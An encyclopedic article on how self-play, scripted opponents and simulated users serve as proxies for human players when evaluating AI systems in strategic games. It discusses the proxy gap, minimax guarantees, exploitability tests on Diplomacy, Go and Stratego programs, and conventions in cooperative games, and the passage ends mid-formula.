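# Self-Play and Scripted Opponents as Proxies for Human Players in Strategic Evaluations

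## Strategic evaluations and the opponents they use

A strategic evaluation is a test of an AI system in which the result depends on the choices of the tested system and at least one other player. Examples include haggling over a price, playing poker, dividing a sum of money, and playing a cooking game in which two chefs share a kitchen. An arithmetic exam is not strategic, because the right answers don't depend on what anyone else does. Interest in strategic evaluations has grown as developers build language models into agents that negotiate, make purchases and answer customers. Anyone who deploys such an agent wants to know how it will bargain, cooperate, compete or deceive when it deals with people.

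Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so the other player in a strategic evaluation is usually not human. A proxy opponent is a non-human player that stands in for the people a claim is about. How much one can infer about play with people from a result against a proxy depends on the game, the proxy and the exact wording of the claim.

### A game in four cells

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. The point values below are from *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), in which participants received their points as small cash payments. The first number in each cell is the tested system's score.

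| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **System cooperates** | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| **System defects** | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

The system scores more points by defecting, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, even though both players would prefer 70 points to 30. The game is not zero-sum, because in a zero-sum game, such as two-player poker, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so no outcome is better for both players than another.

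Against a player who cooperates with probability *q*, a system that always cooperates expects 70*q* points, and one that always defects expects 100*q* + 30(1 − *q*), which is 30 + 70*q*. The defector's expected score is therefore 30 points higher whatever the value of *q*. Among the American participants, 49% cooperated with a human partner, so against them the cooperator would average about 34 points and the defector about 64. Testing each system against a copy of itself reverses the ranking, with 70 points for the cooperator and 30 for the defector, because the cooperator then faces an opponent that always cooperates and the defector faces one that always defects.

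### From copies to people

Self-play is play between copies of the same system. The term covers both training, in which a system improves by playing itself, and testing. Copies need only computing time, are always available, and match the tested system exactly in skill. However, they do not provide a fixed standard of comparison, as the two simple systems show. Copies can also share conventions that nobody else uses. A convention is one of several equally workable ways of coordinating, and it works only if both sides use it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions programs for the cooperative card game Hanabi that learned to give the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was playable. A copy acts on that hint at once, but a person would not know what it meant.

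Cross-play sets systems against others that were trained or built separately. It takes more resources than self-play because the evaluator needs access to several systems, but it removes the private understanding between copies of the same system. In a large recent example, *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) ran a tournament among twelve language models, with 40,412 matches over 50 computer-generated betting games and no human players. Its measure of strength, in chips per game, sums to zero over the twelve models, so each model's figure describes its standing among the other eleven and would change if some of them were replaced.

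A scripted opponent is a program that follows a fixed rule, such as repeating the other player's last move. It is easy to run and repeatable, and the evaluator knows exactly how it works. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used 15 scripts in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors. Some applied a simple rule to the last few moves and followed it 90% of the time, while others predicted the player's next move from earlier patterns and countered it. Scripts like these measure how well a player finds and uses an opponent's weakness. The size of a strategy's weakness is called its exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent could win against it beyond the value of the game (what a player gets when both sides play an equilibrium). In rock-paper-scissors, choosing among the three moves at random with equal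 probability has an exploitability of zero, while always choosing rock loses every round once the opponent notices.

In an earlier experiment, 411 people had played against the same 15 scripts, so Wang and colleagues could compare people and models under identical conditions. Three of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1, won more often than people did against the scripts with simple rules. This is good evidence that those three detect patterns faster than people do. But no model played a person, so the results don't show how any of the four would fare against one.

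Human stand-ins are programs built to act like people, either by imitating recorded human play or by prompting a language model to take a human role. The effort they take depends on the recordings or checks they rely on. Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games between pairs of people for each kitchen layout of a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, and trained a program to predict the human player's next action. The imitations sometimes got stuck walking into each other repeatedly, so the researchers added a rule that made them take a random step when this happened. Karpus and colleagues used a cruder stand-in, an "AI" partner that cooperated as often as people had in the same role but reproduced nothing else about how people play.

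Strategic evaluations can also use people as opponents. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, brought 72 students into a laboratory for sessions of about an hour and a half and paid them an average of £17 each. Of the 1,163 people who logged in to the Japanese experiment of Karpus and colleagues, 600 completed it. An evaluator can choose whom to recruit and what to tell them, but cannot reset them between games or make them repeat a choice exactly. Human opponents are still the standard for claims about people. Lin and Kraus, in *Automated Negotiations*, a review of programs that bargain with humans, say that testing such a program against other automated agents is not enough, even when those agents imitate people of limited rationality.

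### The proxy gap

Write *J*(*m*, *Q*) for the average result of a model *m* against opponents drawn from a proxy population *Q*. The result can be a score, a success rate or the frequency of some act. The test measures *J*(*m*, *Q*). The claim concerns *J*(*m*, *H*), where *H* is a population of humans playing under stated conditions. The difference is the proxy gap:

$$G(m) = J(m,Q) - J(m,H)$$

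The clearest measurements of this gap come from customer service, where the second party is a customer with a request and not a rival, though the inference has the same form. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, and then gave the same role to 31 language models. The agent under test stayed the same. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in as many as 77.8% with a simulated customer, a gap of 14 points. Four models that other researchers had trained specially to imitate people or users gave success rates below the human figure, so the sign of the gap depended on the proxy. (Zhou and colleagues put this down to the four models' trouble in following complex instructions, not to greater realism.)

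A small average gap can be misleading. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, picked 18 tasks from the same benchmark, three at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks on which the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer in five attempts up to tasks on which it always had. Simulated success thus averaged 50% by construction, and success with American participants came to 45.2%. A gap of five points looks tolerable. Level by level it was much worse. On the hardest tasks, where the simulated rate was zero, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people; where the simulated rate was 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%. Seshadri and colleagues therefore average the absolute differences,

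$$\sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

where *s* is the success rate at difficulty level *i* and *w* the share of human attempts at that level. This gives 15.1 points, three times the plain difference, because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. Some of the discrepancy on the hardest tasks is probably luck, since a task picked for failing five times out of five will often do better on a sixth try. That explanation does much less for the tasks at 60%.

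### Outcome and conduct

*J* can measure either outcome or conduct. Outcome is the score or deal a player reaches, and conduct is how often a certain act, such as a lie or a defection, occurs during play. In the prisoner's dilemma, points measure outcome and the rate of cooperation measures conduct.

A model can match the results of perfect play without playing the same way. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of their betting games exactly and had models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five strongest models broke even, which is the best possible result against that strategy. But equilibrium play in these games mixes its moves at random, and the strongest models almost always gave the same answer to the same situation. An opponent that looked for predictable habits could in principle have exploited this, although the researchers estimate that it was worth only about 0.06 chips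 a deal.

An evaluation needs to define a good outcome, because a negotiating program can do well by one measure and poorly by another. Lin and Kraus list several measures, including the program's own payoff, the combined payoff for both sides, and the share of talks that end in agreement.

A strategic disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way, such as cooperating, lying or retaliating, across a stated range of opponents and situations. Claims about such a disposition are based on observed behavior, and a defection rate against one script covers only one point in that range.

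### Level, order and direction

A large proxy gap does not necessarily invalidate a conclusion. Suppose two models, A and B, sell goods first to a scripted buyer and then to people, and each is scored by the percentage of the available gain it keeps.

| | Scripted buyer | People | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 72 | 55 | 17 |
| **Model B** | 64 | 49 | 15 |

The level does not transfer: anyone who reports that model A keeps 72% of the gain will be badly wrong about people. The order does, since A beats B in both columns. The reason is visible in a line of algebra:

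$$J(A,H) - J(B,H) = [J(A,Q) - J(B,Q)] - [G(A) - G(B)]$$

The lead among people is 6 points, which is the 8-point lead against the script minus the 2-point difference between the two gaps. A gap of the same size for every model doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can be wrong when the gaps differ by more than the models' scores do, as they did for the always-cooperating and always-defecting systems. Self-play overstated the first system's score by about 36 points and understated the second's by about 34.

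The direction of a change's effect can transfer from scripted opponents to people even when its size does not. For example, an instruction to open with a higher price might add five points to A's score against the script but only one against people. Economists have debated the same distinction in asking what laboratory experiments reveal about real markets. *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) treats a result as a function of many causes, of which the experimenter varies one. The size of the effect carries over only if that cause acts linearly and independently of the others. For the direction to carry over, it is enough that increasing the cause always moves the result the same way, whatever the values of the other causes.

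In the *Overcooked* study, Carroll and colleagues compared programs trained in self-play with programs trained alongside an imitation of human play. When they tested both with a second imitation, built from separate recordings, the self-play programs did much worse. They also did worse with real people in most kitchen layouts, but the gap was smaller than with the imitation.

When opponents respond to what a system does, changing the opponent can reverse the effect of the same action. For example, a threat that makes a program concede may make a person walk out.

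### Where the gap comes from

Proxies act differently from people. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 29% of the human customers' messages were short, compared with 1% of those from the model GPT-4o. The simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and to stay polite when the agent made mistakes, which made the agent's work easier. How much such differences matter depends on the game. In two-player zero-sum games, for example, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, human or not.

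A second source is the tested system's own information. The system may play differently against an identical opponent because its prompt, or something it notices during play, changes what it expects. Shadarevian and colleagues isolated this kind of effect by having models play the same programs on the same deals, with and without the program's strategy written out in the prompt. Disclosing the strategy improved the models' results by about 0.7 chips a game. Most tests reveal far less about the opponent, but the experiment shows that results can change while the opponent's behaviour stays fixed.

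The remaining source is that people change their play when they know they face a machine. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found that 56% of participants cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when their human partner made the decision and 49% when ChatGPT made it on the partner's behalf. This drop did not appear when participants did not know which of the two was deciding. The description of *H* should therefore include the opponent label, meaning what a player is told about who or what it is playing against, whether or not it is true.

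People sometimes treat machines more leniently than they treat other people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Lin and Kraus cite an experiment in which people rejected unfair offers less often when a computer had made them. People can also misjudge how a machine will play. Barak and Costa-Gomes used a guessing game in which three players each name a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins, so the equilibrium choice is zero. Their students guessed 29 on average against each other and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Those who chose zero against the models often cited the models' reasoning ability, although both models had picked 50.

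### Which humans

*H* also depends on which people the evaluator recruits. In a trust game, where the second player can repay the first player's trust or keep the larger share, Karpus and colleagues found that 75% of Americans repaid a human and 34% repaid an AI partner. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. An evaluator who recruited only Americans would conclude that people exploit cooperative machines, though the Japanese results give no firm evidence of it.

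Differences within one country can be equally large. Seshadri and colleagues report that the same agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The figures were 52.1% and 33.4% among people aged 55 and over, though the 33.4% is based on only 22 participants. People also differ in skill. Only a sixth of the students in the guessing game met a strict test of strategic reasoning, and the shift towards lower numbers against language models came mainly from them. Wang and colleagues caution that their account of human play describes an average, and that expert players would probably model their opponents more deeply.

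A result from human players is therefore an average over groups, weighted by each group's share of the people recruited. The agent's success rate would be 45% with equal numbers from the two dialect groups, but would rise to 49.5% if 90% of the players spoke Standard American English, even if the agent and players behaved exactly as before.

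## Two-player zero-sum games: what self-play guarantees against people

In two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium play guarantees the same minimum result whichever people the evaluator recruits, and the proof does not depend on how people behave. Self-play training is meant to produce policies (complete plans for playing, including any random choices) that are close to equilibrium, but in large games nobody can measure exactly how close a trained program is.

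### The guarantee, step by step

Write *u*(*a*, *b*) for the average score of a player who uses policy *a* against policy *b*. In a symmetric zero-sum game the two seats are alike, so *u*(*b*, *a*) = −*u*(*a*, *b*). Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric as it stands, and Go becomes symmetric if a coin toss decides who moves first. Now let a policy π play its own copy:

$$u(\pi,\pi) = -u(\pi,\pi), \quad \text{so} \quad u(\pi,\pi) = 0$$

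Every policy ties with itself on average. A beginner and a champion both score zero in self-play, so the score doesn't measure skill. The useful measure is how much a different player could win against the policy by taking the copy's place.

Suppose two copies of π form an equilibrium within ε, meaning that neither copy could raise its average score by more than ε by changing its own policy. Then for every policy σ,

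$$u(\sigma,\pi) \le u(\pi,\pi) + \varepsilon = \varepsilon$$

Whatever σ wins, π loses, and therefore

$$u(\pi,\sigma) = -u(\sigma,\pi) \ge -\varepsilon$$

These lines hold for any σ, whether it is the policy of a beginner, a world champion or someone who has studied π for months. Game theorists call this the minimax guarantee. In a game without draws, if a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and ε is 0.02, π wins at least 49% of its games in the long run against any opponent.

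The same holds for any mixture of opponents, so *J*(π, *H*) is at least −ε for every human population *H*. Since the self-play score is zero, the proxy gap *G*(π) equals −*J*(π, *H*) and can't exceed ε. Self-play can therefore overstate the system's performance against people by at most ε, but it can understate it by any amount.

The bound also holds against a person who learns from one game to the next. Even someone who changes plans after every game is using some policy in each one. The expected loss over *n* games is therefore at most *n*ε, provided that π makes its random choices independently in each game, although any single game can still go badly.

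Two conditions of the guarantee are easy to overlook. The system must use the same policy against people that the proof covers, and a language model may not do so once its prompt changes. The scoring must also be zero-sum. Ordinary haggling isn't, because both sides lose when talks fail, but the strictly competitive version of the bargaining game Deal or No Deal is.

### A floor under the score

An equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average score, but another strategy may score higher against a particular person. If a person plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, always playing paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, that averages 0.25 per round. The equilibrium strategy, which picks each move a third of the time, averages 0.

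| Policy | Against the rock-leaning person | Against someone who always plays scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each move a third of the time** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Always paper** | 0.25 | −1 | 1 |
| **Equilibrium play in 90% of rounds, paper in the rest** | 0.025 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

An evaluator who tested these policies on recordings of the rock-leaning person would rank always-paper first, and that ranking would hold as long as the person kept the habit. But a person who notices can switch to scissors and win a point every round. If the chance of scissors-only play is *p*, always-paper's expected score per round is 0.25(1 − *p*) − *p*, which is positive only when *p* is below one fifth. The mixed policy in the last row gains a tenth as much against the habit and loses a tenth as much against scissors, so it breaks even at the same *p*.

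We therefore can't tell from exploitability alone which of two systems would win more against people. That depends on how people play and how quickly they adapt, which only games against human players or a good proxy can show.

Rock-paper-scissors is also unusual because every move does equally well against an equilibrium player, who mixes evenly. In larger games many moves are errors, and a near-equilibrium policy profits from them without having to detect them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an early example from poker, in which the program Libratus outplayed champions in 2017 with aggressive "overbets" that top players did not use at the time. An unfamiliar bet in two-player poker can work even if the other player doesn't understand it, unlike a hint in Hanabi.

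### Why trained programs fall short of equilibrium

Idealised forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but training on a real game breaks the assumptions behind the proofs. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved convergence for an exact version of their method, which visits every state infinitely often and considers every legal action. In practice, their program considered only 50 candidate actions per player at a time, which a neural network proposed from an enormous number of legal actions.

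Learning can also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose two copies learn rock-paper-scissors by moving towards whatever beats the other's recent play. If both lean towards rock, both shift to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each shift improves play against the latest opponent, but the copies may get no closer to playing all three moves equally often.

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, designed a remedy for this cycling. They changed the score during training to

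$$\tilde r = r - \eta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \eta \log \frac{\pi'(b)}{\pi'_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

where *r* is the ordinary score, *a* and *b* are the two players' moves, π and π′ their policies, and η sets the strength of the correction. A player pays for choosing a move more often than a reference policy would, and collects the opponent's payment, so the modified game is still zero-sum. Learning on the modified game settles at one point. That point becomes the new reference, and repeating the procedure leads, in theory, to an equilibrium of the original game. The size of the remaining ε is another matter. In Stratego, the researchers note, working out a best response during training is computationally intractable, and exploitability can't be computed without one.

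Self-play is also limited because a program learns mainly about positions its copies create. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, measured a related problem in their Stratego program, Ataraxos. Before each move, Ataraxos searches by simulating possible continuations, with its own network playing both sides. A penalty normally keeps the chosen move close to what the network would have played without the search. With this penalty, the search raised the program's rating from 2095 to 2218, but removing the penalty lowered the rating to 1733 because the search overfitted to quirks of the network that other opponents did not share.

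Wins can also form a cycle. Always-paper beats always-rock by a point a round and the rock-leaning person by a quarter of a point, but it loses every round to always-scissors. Someone who saw only the first two results might rank it above all three opponents. Rating systems such as Elo hide these cycles because they give each player a single number and predict results from the difference, and such numbers cannot represent a cycle. So a program's wins over two other programs do not establish how it would do against a third player, human or not.

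### Testing exploitability: DORA

In a large game, an evaluator can freeze the system and train an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent's winnings give a lower bound on exploitability, since a best response would win at least as much. This test can prove that the system has a weakness but not that it has none, because an opponent that fails may have been badly trained.

Bakhtin and colleagues ran both this test and games against people, so their results are unusually useful despite their age. Diplomacy is a war game on a map of Europe in which all players reveal their orders at once. The team's program, DORA, learned the two-player variant, France against Austria, entirely through self-play. The researchers then invited top players of that variant to play DORA and let them play as many practice games as they liked before the games that counted.

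DORA scored 87% over 26 counted games. It won all 13 as Austria and scored 73% as France, the much harder side. The headline figure is 78% because the researchers removed part of the luck. Each turn, they recorded the probabilities with which DORA chose among its orders. Suppose it plays one order with probability 60% and another with 40%, and the human's move makes them worth 2 and −3 points. The average is zero, so if DORA draws the first order, it gains 2 points by luck, and the researchers subtract them. This correction adds no bias, and it roughly halved the variance in informal test matches. The researchers had committed to it before assembling the human results. The nine-point drop suggests that DORA's random draws had been rather lucky.

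Then came the exploiters, which played against a frozen DORA.

| Training method for the exploiter | Win rate against DORA |
|---|---|
| **Resume DORA's own training, one side frozen** | 90.5% |
| **Standard reinforcement learning, DORA as a black box** | 77.0% |
| **Resume training, but learn only to judge positions** | 65.7% |

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, equal players average 0.5 over both seats, so the best exploiter's result means that DORA's exploitability is at least 0.405 out of a possible 0.5. At that level, the minimax guarantee offers almost no protection. DORA beat the top players because they had not found what the exploiter found, even though its policy was far from unbeatable. An evaluator who had stopped at the third method would have reported an exploitability of about 0.16, so reports of such tests should always include how the exploiter was trained and how much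 compute it used.

Bakhtin and colleagues explain that exploiting a fixed opponent is easier here than being unexploitable, because only an unexploitable player has to balance the probabilities of its own moves correctly in every position. With more than two players, even the theoretical guarantee no longer holds. A version of DORA trained for the full seven-player game scored slightly less than an equal share against six copies of a strong program built on human data.

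### The attacks on Go programs

DORA's weakness might have been due to its use of a new method in an obscure variant. Go was a harder test because KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, had been public since 2019 and professionals used it for practice and analysis. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that played against a frozen KataGo and used its network to predict its replies.

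Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against premature passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. But when they attacked the repaired program again, they found a more serious weakness.

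The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, far more than it needs to outplay any human, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined ten million positions a move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

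This adversary plays Go badly. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points in games recorded on the team's *Human games* page. The results form a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary. This large cycle includes a program stronger than the best humans, although some theorists had argued that such cycles fade as players get stronger.

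People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer assistance, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. Against a different program, Leela Zero, Pelrine won six of nine games, while the trained adversary, which still predicted KataGo's replies, won only 6.1%. Nine games is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that a person can apply the general idea of an attack to a new opponent, rather than only its details as a program does.

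So *J*(*m*, *H*) can change even when the program stays the same. Years of human play had apparently not exposed the weakness, but people learned to exploit it from one set of published games. Players outside the team soon reproduced the attack against KataGo and several other leading programs.

Defences against the attack have had limited success. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The original adversary won none of its 50 games against one later network, but after further training it won 47%, at 4,096 positions a move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and also ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other.

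| Defence | New adversary's wins, defender examining 512 positions a move | New adversary's wins, defender examining 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play from attack positions** | 91% | 56% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | 81% | 42% |

Each of the four figures comes from a different adversary, and the two in the first row were measured against successive KataGo networks, so the table shows that neither defence held but gives little evidence about which was better. More search reduced the vulnerability but didn't remove it. At a moderate level of search, defenders from the nine rounds won more than 95% of their games against the adversaries they had trained against. For an evaluator, the most practical lesson in the series is that a fair test of a repaired system requires training a new adversary against it, because the old adversary has become a scripted opponent that the system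 was trained to beat.

The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that program too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play itself is a likely cause, since a program that plays only its equal may never explore the positions it misjudges. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about this work, argues that rings are so rare in self-play that the network sees too few to learn them, and that its knowledge of ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over. The commenter adds that an adversary probably settles on the first one or two flaws it finds and leaves many others undiscovered.

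A more recent match tested this kind of program's ordinary strength, whereas Pelrine's games tested its worst case. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, gives the conditions. Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not think on Shin's time. Shin won that second game by 4.5 points, so KataGo had made up roughly 12 points of the handicap. According to the report, Shin kept the position small and mostly avoided fights. Pelrine could give a program nine stones and win by aiming at a known flaw, while Shin, playing sound Go, needed to receive two.

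### Stratego: old programs and strong people

Results in Stratego show that a high score against weak programs can be poor evidence of how well a program plays against people. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. Perolat and colleagues' program, DeepNash, beat eight earlier programs in 97.1% to 100% of games. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 games against people on the Gravon website and reached third place in the site's rankings.

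Sokota and colleagues later re-examined those 50 games. Most of the strong players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also did not know they were facing a program, or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a repeatable weakness. At the 2023 world championship, visitors could play DeepNash knowing it was a program. It won 19 games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it.

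Ataraxos appeared in 2025, and its training cost less than $8,000. It has never played DeepNash, because DeepMind told the Ataraxos team that DeepNash's code no longer works, but both programs have played five of the same opponents.

| Opponent | DeepNash, games won | Ataraxos, games won |
|---|---|---|
| **Asmodeus** | 99.7% | 99% |
| **Celsius** | 98.2% | 98% |
| **Celsius1.1** | 97.9% | 97% |
| **PeternLewis** | 99.9% | 98% |
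| **Vixen** | 100% | 99% |
| **People at a world championship** | 68% of 28 | 95% of 40 |

DeepNash is ahead in all five rows against programs but far behind in the row against people. The small leads could be luck, since Ataraxos played only 100 games against each program. The championship visitors also differed between the two years. Still, the first five rows show no advantage for Ataraxos, which did much better against people. A test cannot separate competent systems when they all win nearly every game. Sokota and colleagues call this set of programs meaningful only as a "sanity check".

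The few remaining losses aren't necessarily a sign of a flaw. Perolat and colleagues found that Celsius1.1 won mostly by attacking early with a high-ranking piece, a gamble that usually fails but occasionally works. Even exact equilibrium play would sometimes lose to that gamble.

The main human test of Ataraxos was a series of 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and its design is worth copying. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, so a weakness he found in one game would still be there in the next. He received a $1,000 fee, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Counting draws as half a win, it scored 85%, close to DeepNash's 84% on Gravon. The Ataraxos result is far stronger because the opponent was more skilled, better informed and paid to find weaknesses.

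A second series gives some evidence on learning. In Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side, a version of Ataraxos without search beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. Niemeijer, by then familiar with how both versions set up their pieces and with much of their style, played another 50 games against a version with search and lost 31 to 14, with 5 draws. Whatever Niemeijer learned in the first 50 games did not make up for the added search.

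Long series against strong people are becoming more common. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained in seven days on four graphics processors to play an online strategy game with hidden information. The program finished first in all ten weekly standings of the public ladder and beat the two strongest humans, 189–67 and 32–18. The 256 games against the first of them are solid evidence of the program's average strength against that player. An evaluator should also compare the early games with the late ones to see whether the player was getting closer to finding a weakness, because a repeatable exploit found in game 200 would barely change the total.

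## Cooperative and many-player games: when conventions do not carry over

The proof of the minimax guarantee assumes that whatever the opponent wins, the system loses. This assumption fails in common-payoff games, such as Hanabi or *Overcooked*, because the players receive the same score. It also fails with three or more players, because any of the others can gain what one player loses. In both kinds of game, a system can do very well with copies of itself and badly with people, even if it plays an exact equilibrium.

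### From a floor to a ceiling

Let *u*(*a*, *b*) now stand for the score that both players receive. If two copies of a policy π form an equilibrium within ε, then for every policy σ

$$u(\pi,\sigma) \le u(\pi,\pi) + \varepsilon$$

The same condition that gave π a minimum score against every opponent in a zero-sum game gives it a maximum score with every partner in a cooperative game. No partner can raise the pair's score more than ε above the self-play score, but nothing limits how far a partner can lower it. The proxy gap *G*(π) is therefore at least −ε. Self-play can understate the system's score with people by at most ε but can overstate it by any amount, the reverse of the zero-sum result.

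A partner's mistakes can also lower a program's score, whereas an opponent's mistakes can raise it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games in which a program plans for a perfect human player. In the competitive game, the program should score 3 points under its plan, but it gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it should score 8 but gets 1, because it chose a move that scores well only if the human follows up correctly.

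With three players, the guarantee fails even when the points add up to a constant. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cai each name one of the others. If two of them name each other, they split 9 points and the third gets nothing; otherwise everyone gets 3. Ann and Ben naming each other is an equilibrium, and Cai cannot change the result. If a system that learned to play Ann's part then plays in a game where Ben and Cai name each other, its score falls from 4.5 to 0 although its policy is the same.

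### Two conventions with the same self-play score

In a simple matching game, two players each choose convention A or B. Both receive 10 points if they match and 0 otherwise. If a share *q* of people choose A, a system that always chooses A averages 10*q* points when paired with people at random, and one that always chooses B averages 10(1 − *q*).

| System | Self-play | People, 70% of whom use A | People, 20% of whom use A |
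|---|---|---|---|
| **Always A** | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| **Always B** | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| **A or B at random** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In self-play, always-A and always-B score equally and the random system scores lowest. With the first group of people, the random system scores higher than always-B, and with the second it scores higher than always-A. The game has one equilibrium where both players use A and another where both use B. The payoffs are the same, so nothing in the rules favours either. Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the question of which one the players will reach. People often settle it by habit or shared history, but a program that learns only from the rules has access to neither.

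Cross-play shows that the two systems are incompatible, since they score 0 together, but it doesn't show which one suits people. Adding more systems to the pool doesn't help. If nine of ten training runs happen to settle on B, each B system averages 8.9 points with the other nine systems and the A system averages 0, regardless of which convention people use.

Adapting to a partner can help or hurt coordination. Suppose 70% of people start with A and the game lasts ten rounds. If people never change their choice, a system that always plays B averages 30 points, while one that starts with B and then copies the person's previous choice averages 93, because it can lose only the first round. But if people also copy their partner's previous choice, every pair that starts mismatched swaps choices each round and never matches, so the copying system averages 30. An evaluator who replaced these people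 with scripted partners that each keep their first choice would still report 93.

### Seven-player Diplomacy among programs

Allies in Diplomacy have to coordinate in detail, because an attack often needs the support of a second unit and the support order works only if it matches the attack exactly. DORA's seven-player version competed in no-press Diplomacy, which allows no messages, while Cicero, a later program, played the version with messages. In a drawn game, a player's score is the square of the number of supply centres it holds, divided by the sum of all players' squares. The scores add up to 100%, so an equal share among seven players is 14.3%.

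Bakhtin and colleagues seated one copy of a program with six copies of another. One of the programs, SearchBot, plans a turn ahead using networks trained on human games. Another, labeled "human-started" in the table, began with such networks and improved them through self-play.

| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| **DORA** | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| **SearchBot** | DORA | 1.1% |
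| **DORA** | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| **DORA, second training run** | DORA | 3.2% |
| **Human-started program** | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| **Human-started program** | DORA | 3.2% |
| **DORA** | Human-started program | 2.2% |

The first two rows involve the same two programs but give opposite impressions of DORA. A single DORA playing against SearchBots got less than an equal share, while six DORAs facing one SearchBot averaged 16.5% each. The majority sets the conventions, and a lone newcomer does worse because it doesn't know them. An evaluator who fills most seats with copies of the tested system will therefore tend to get a flattering result.

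A difference in skill can't explain the two rows in which DORA played its second training run. If one run had been stronger, it should have scored above 14.3% among six copies of the weaker one. Both scored far below that, which suggests that the same method reached incompatible equilibria from different random starting points. Skill does matter in other match-ups. DORA scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that imitates human play. Its 11.0% among SearchBots probably reflects both SearchBot's greater strength and a mismatch of conventions, and these games can't separate the two.

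No people played in any of them. The "human-like" players were programs built on records of human games, so the 11.0% is a result against stand-ins for people.

### Two hundred games with people

The test with people came a year later, when Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, entered four programs in a tournament. Two of them, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, learned through self-play with a penalty for departing from human habits. In this kind of training each player maximises

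$$u(\pi) - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

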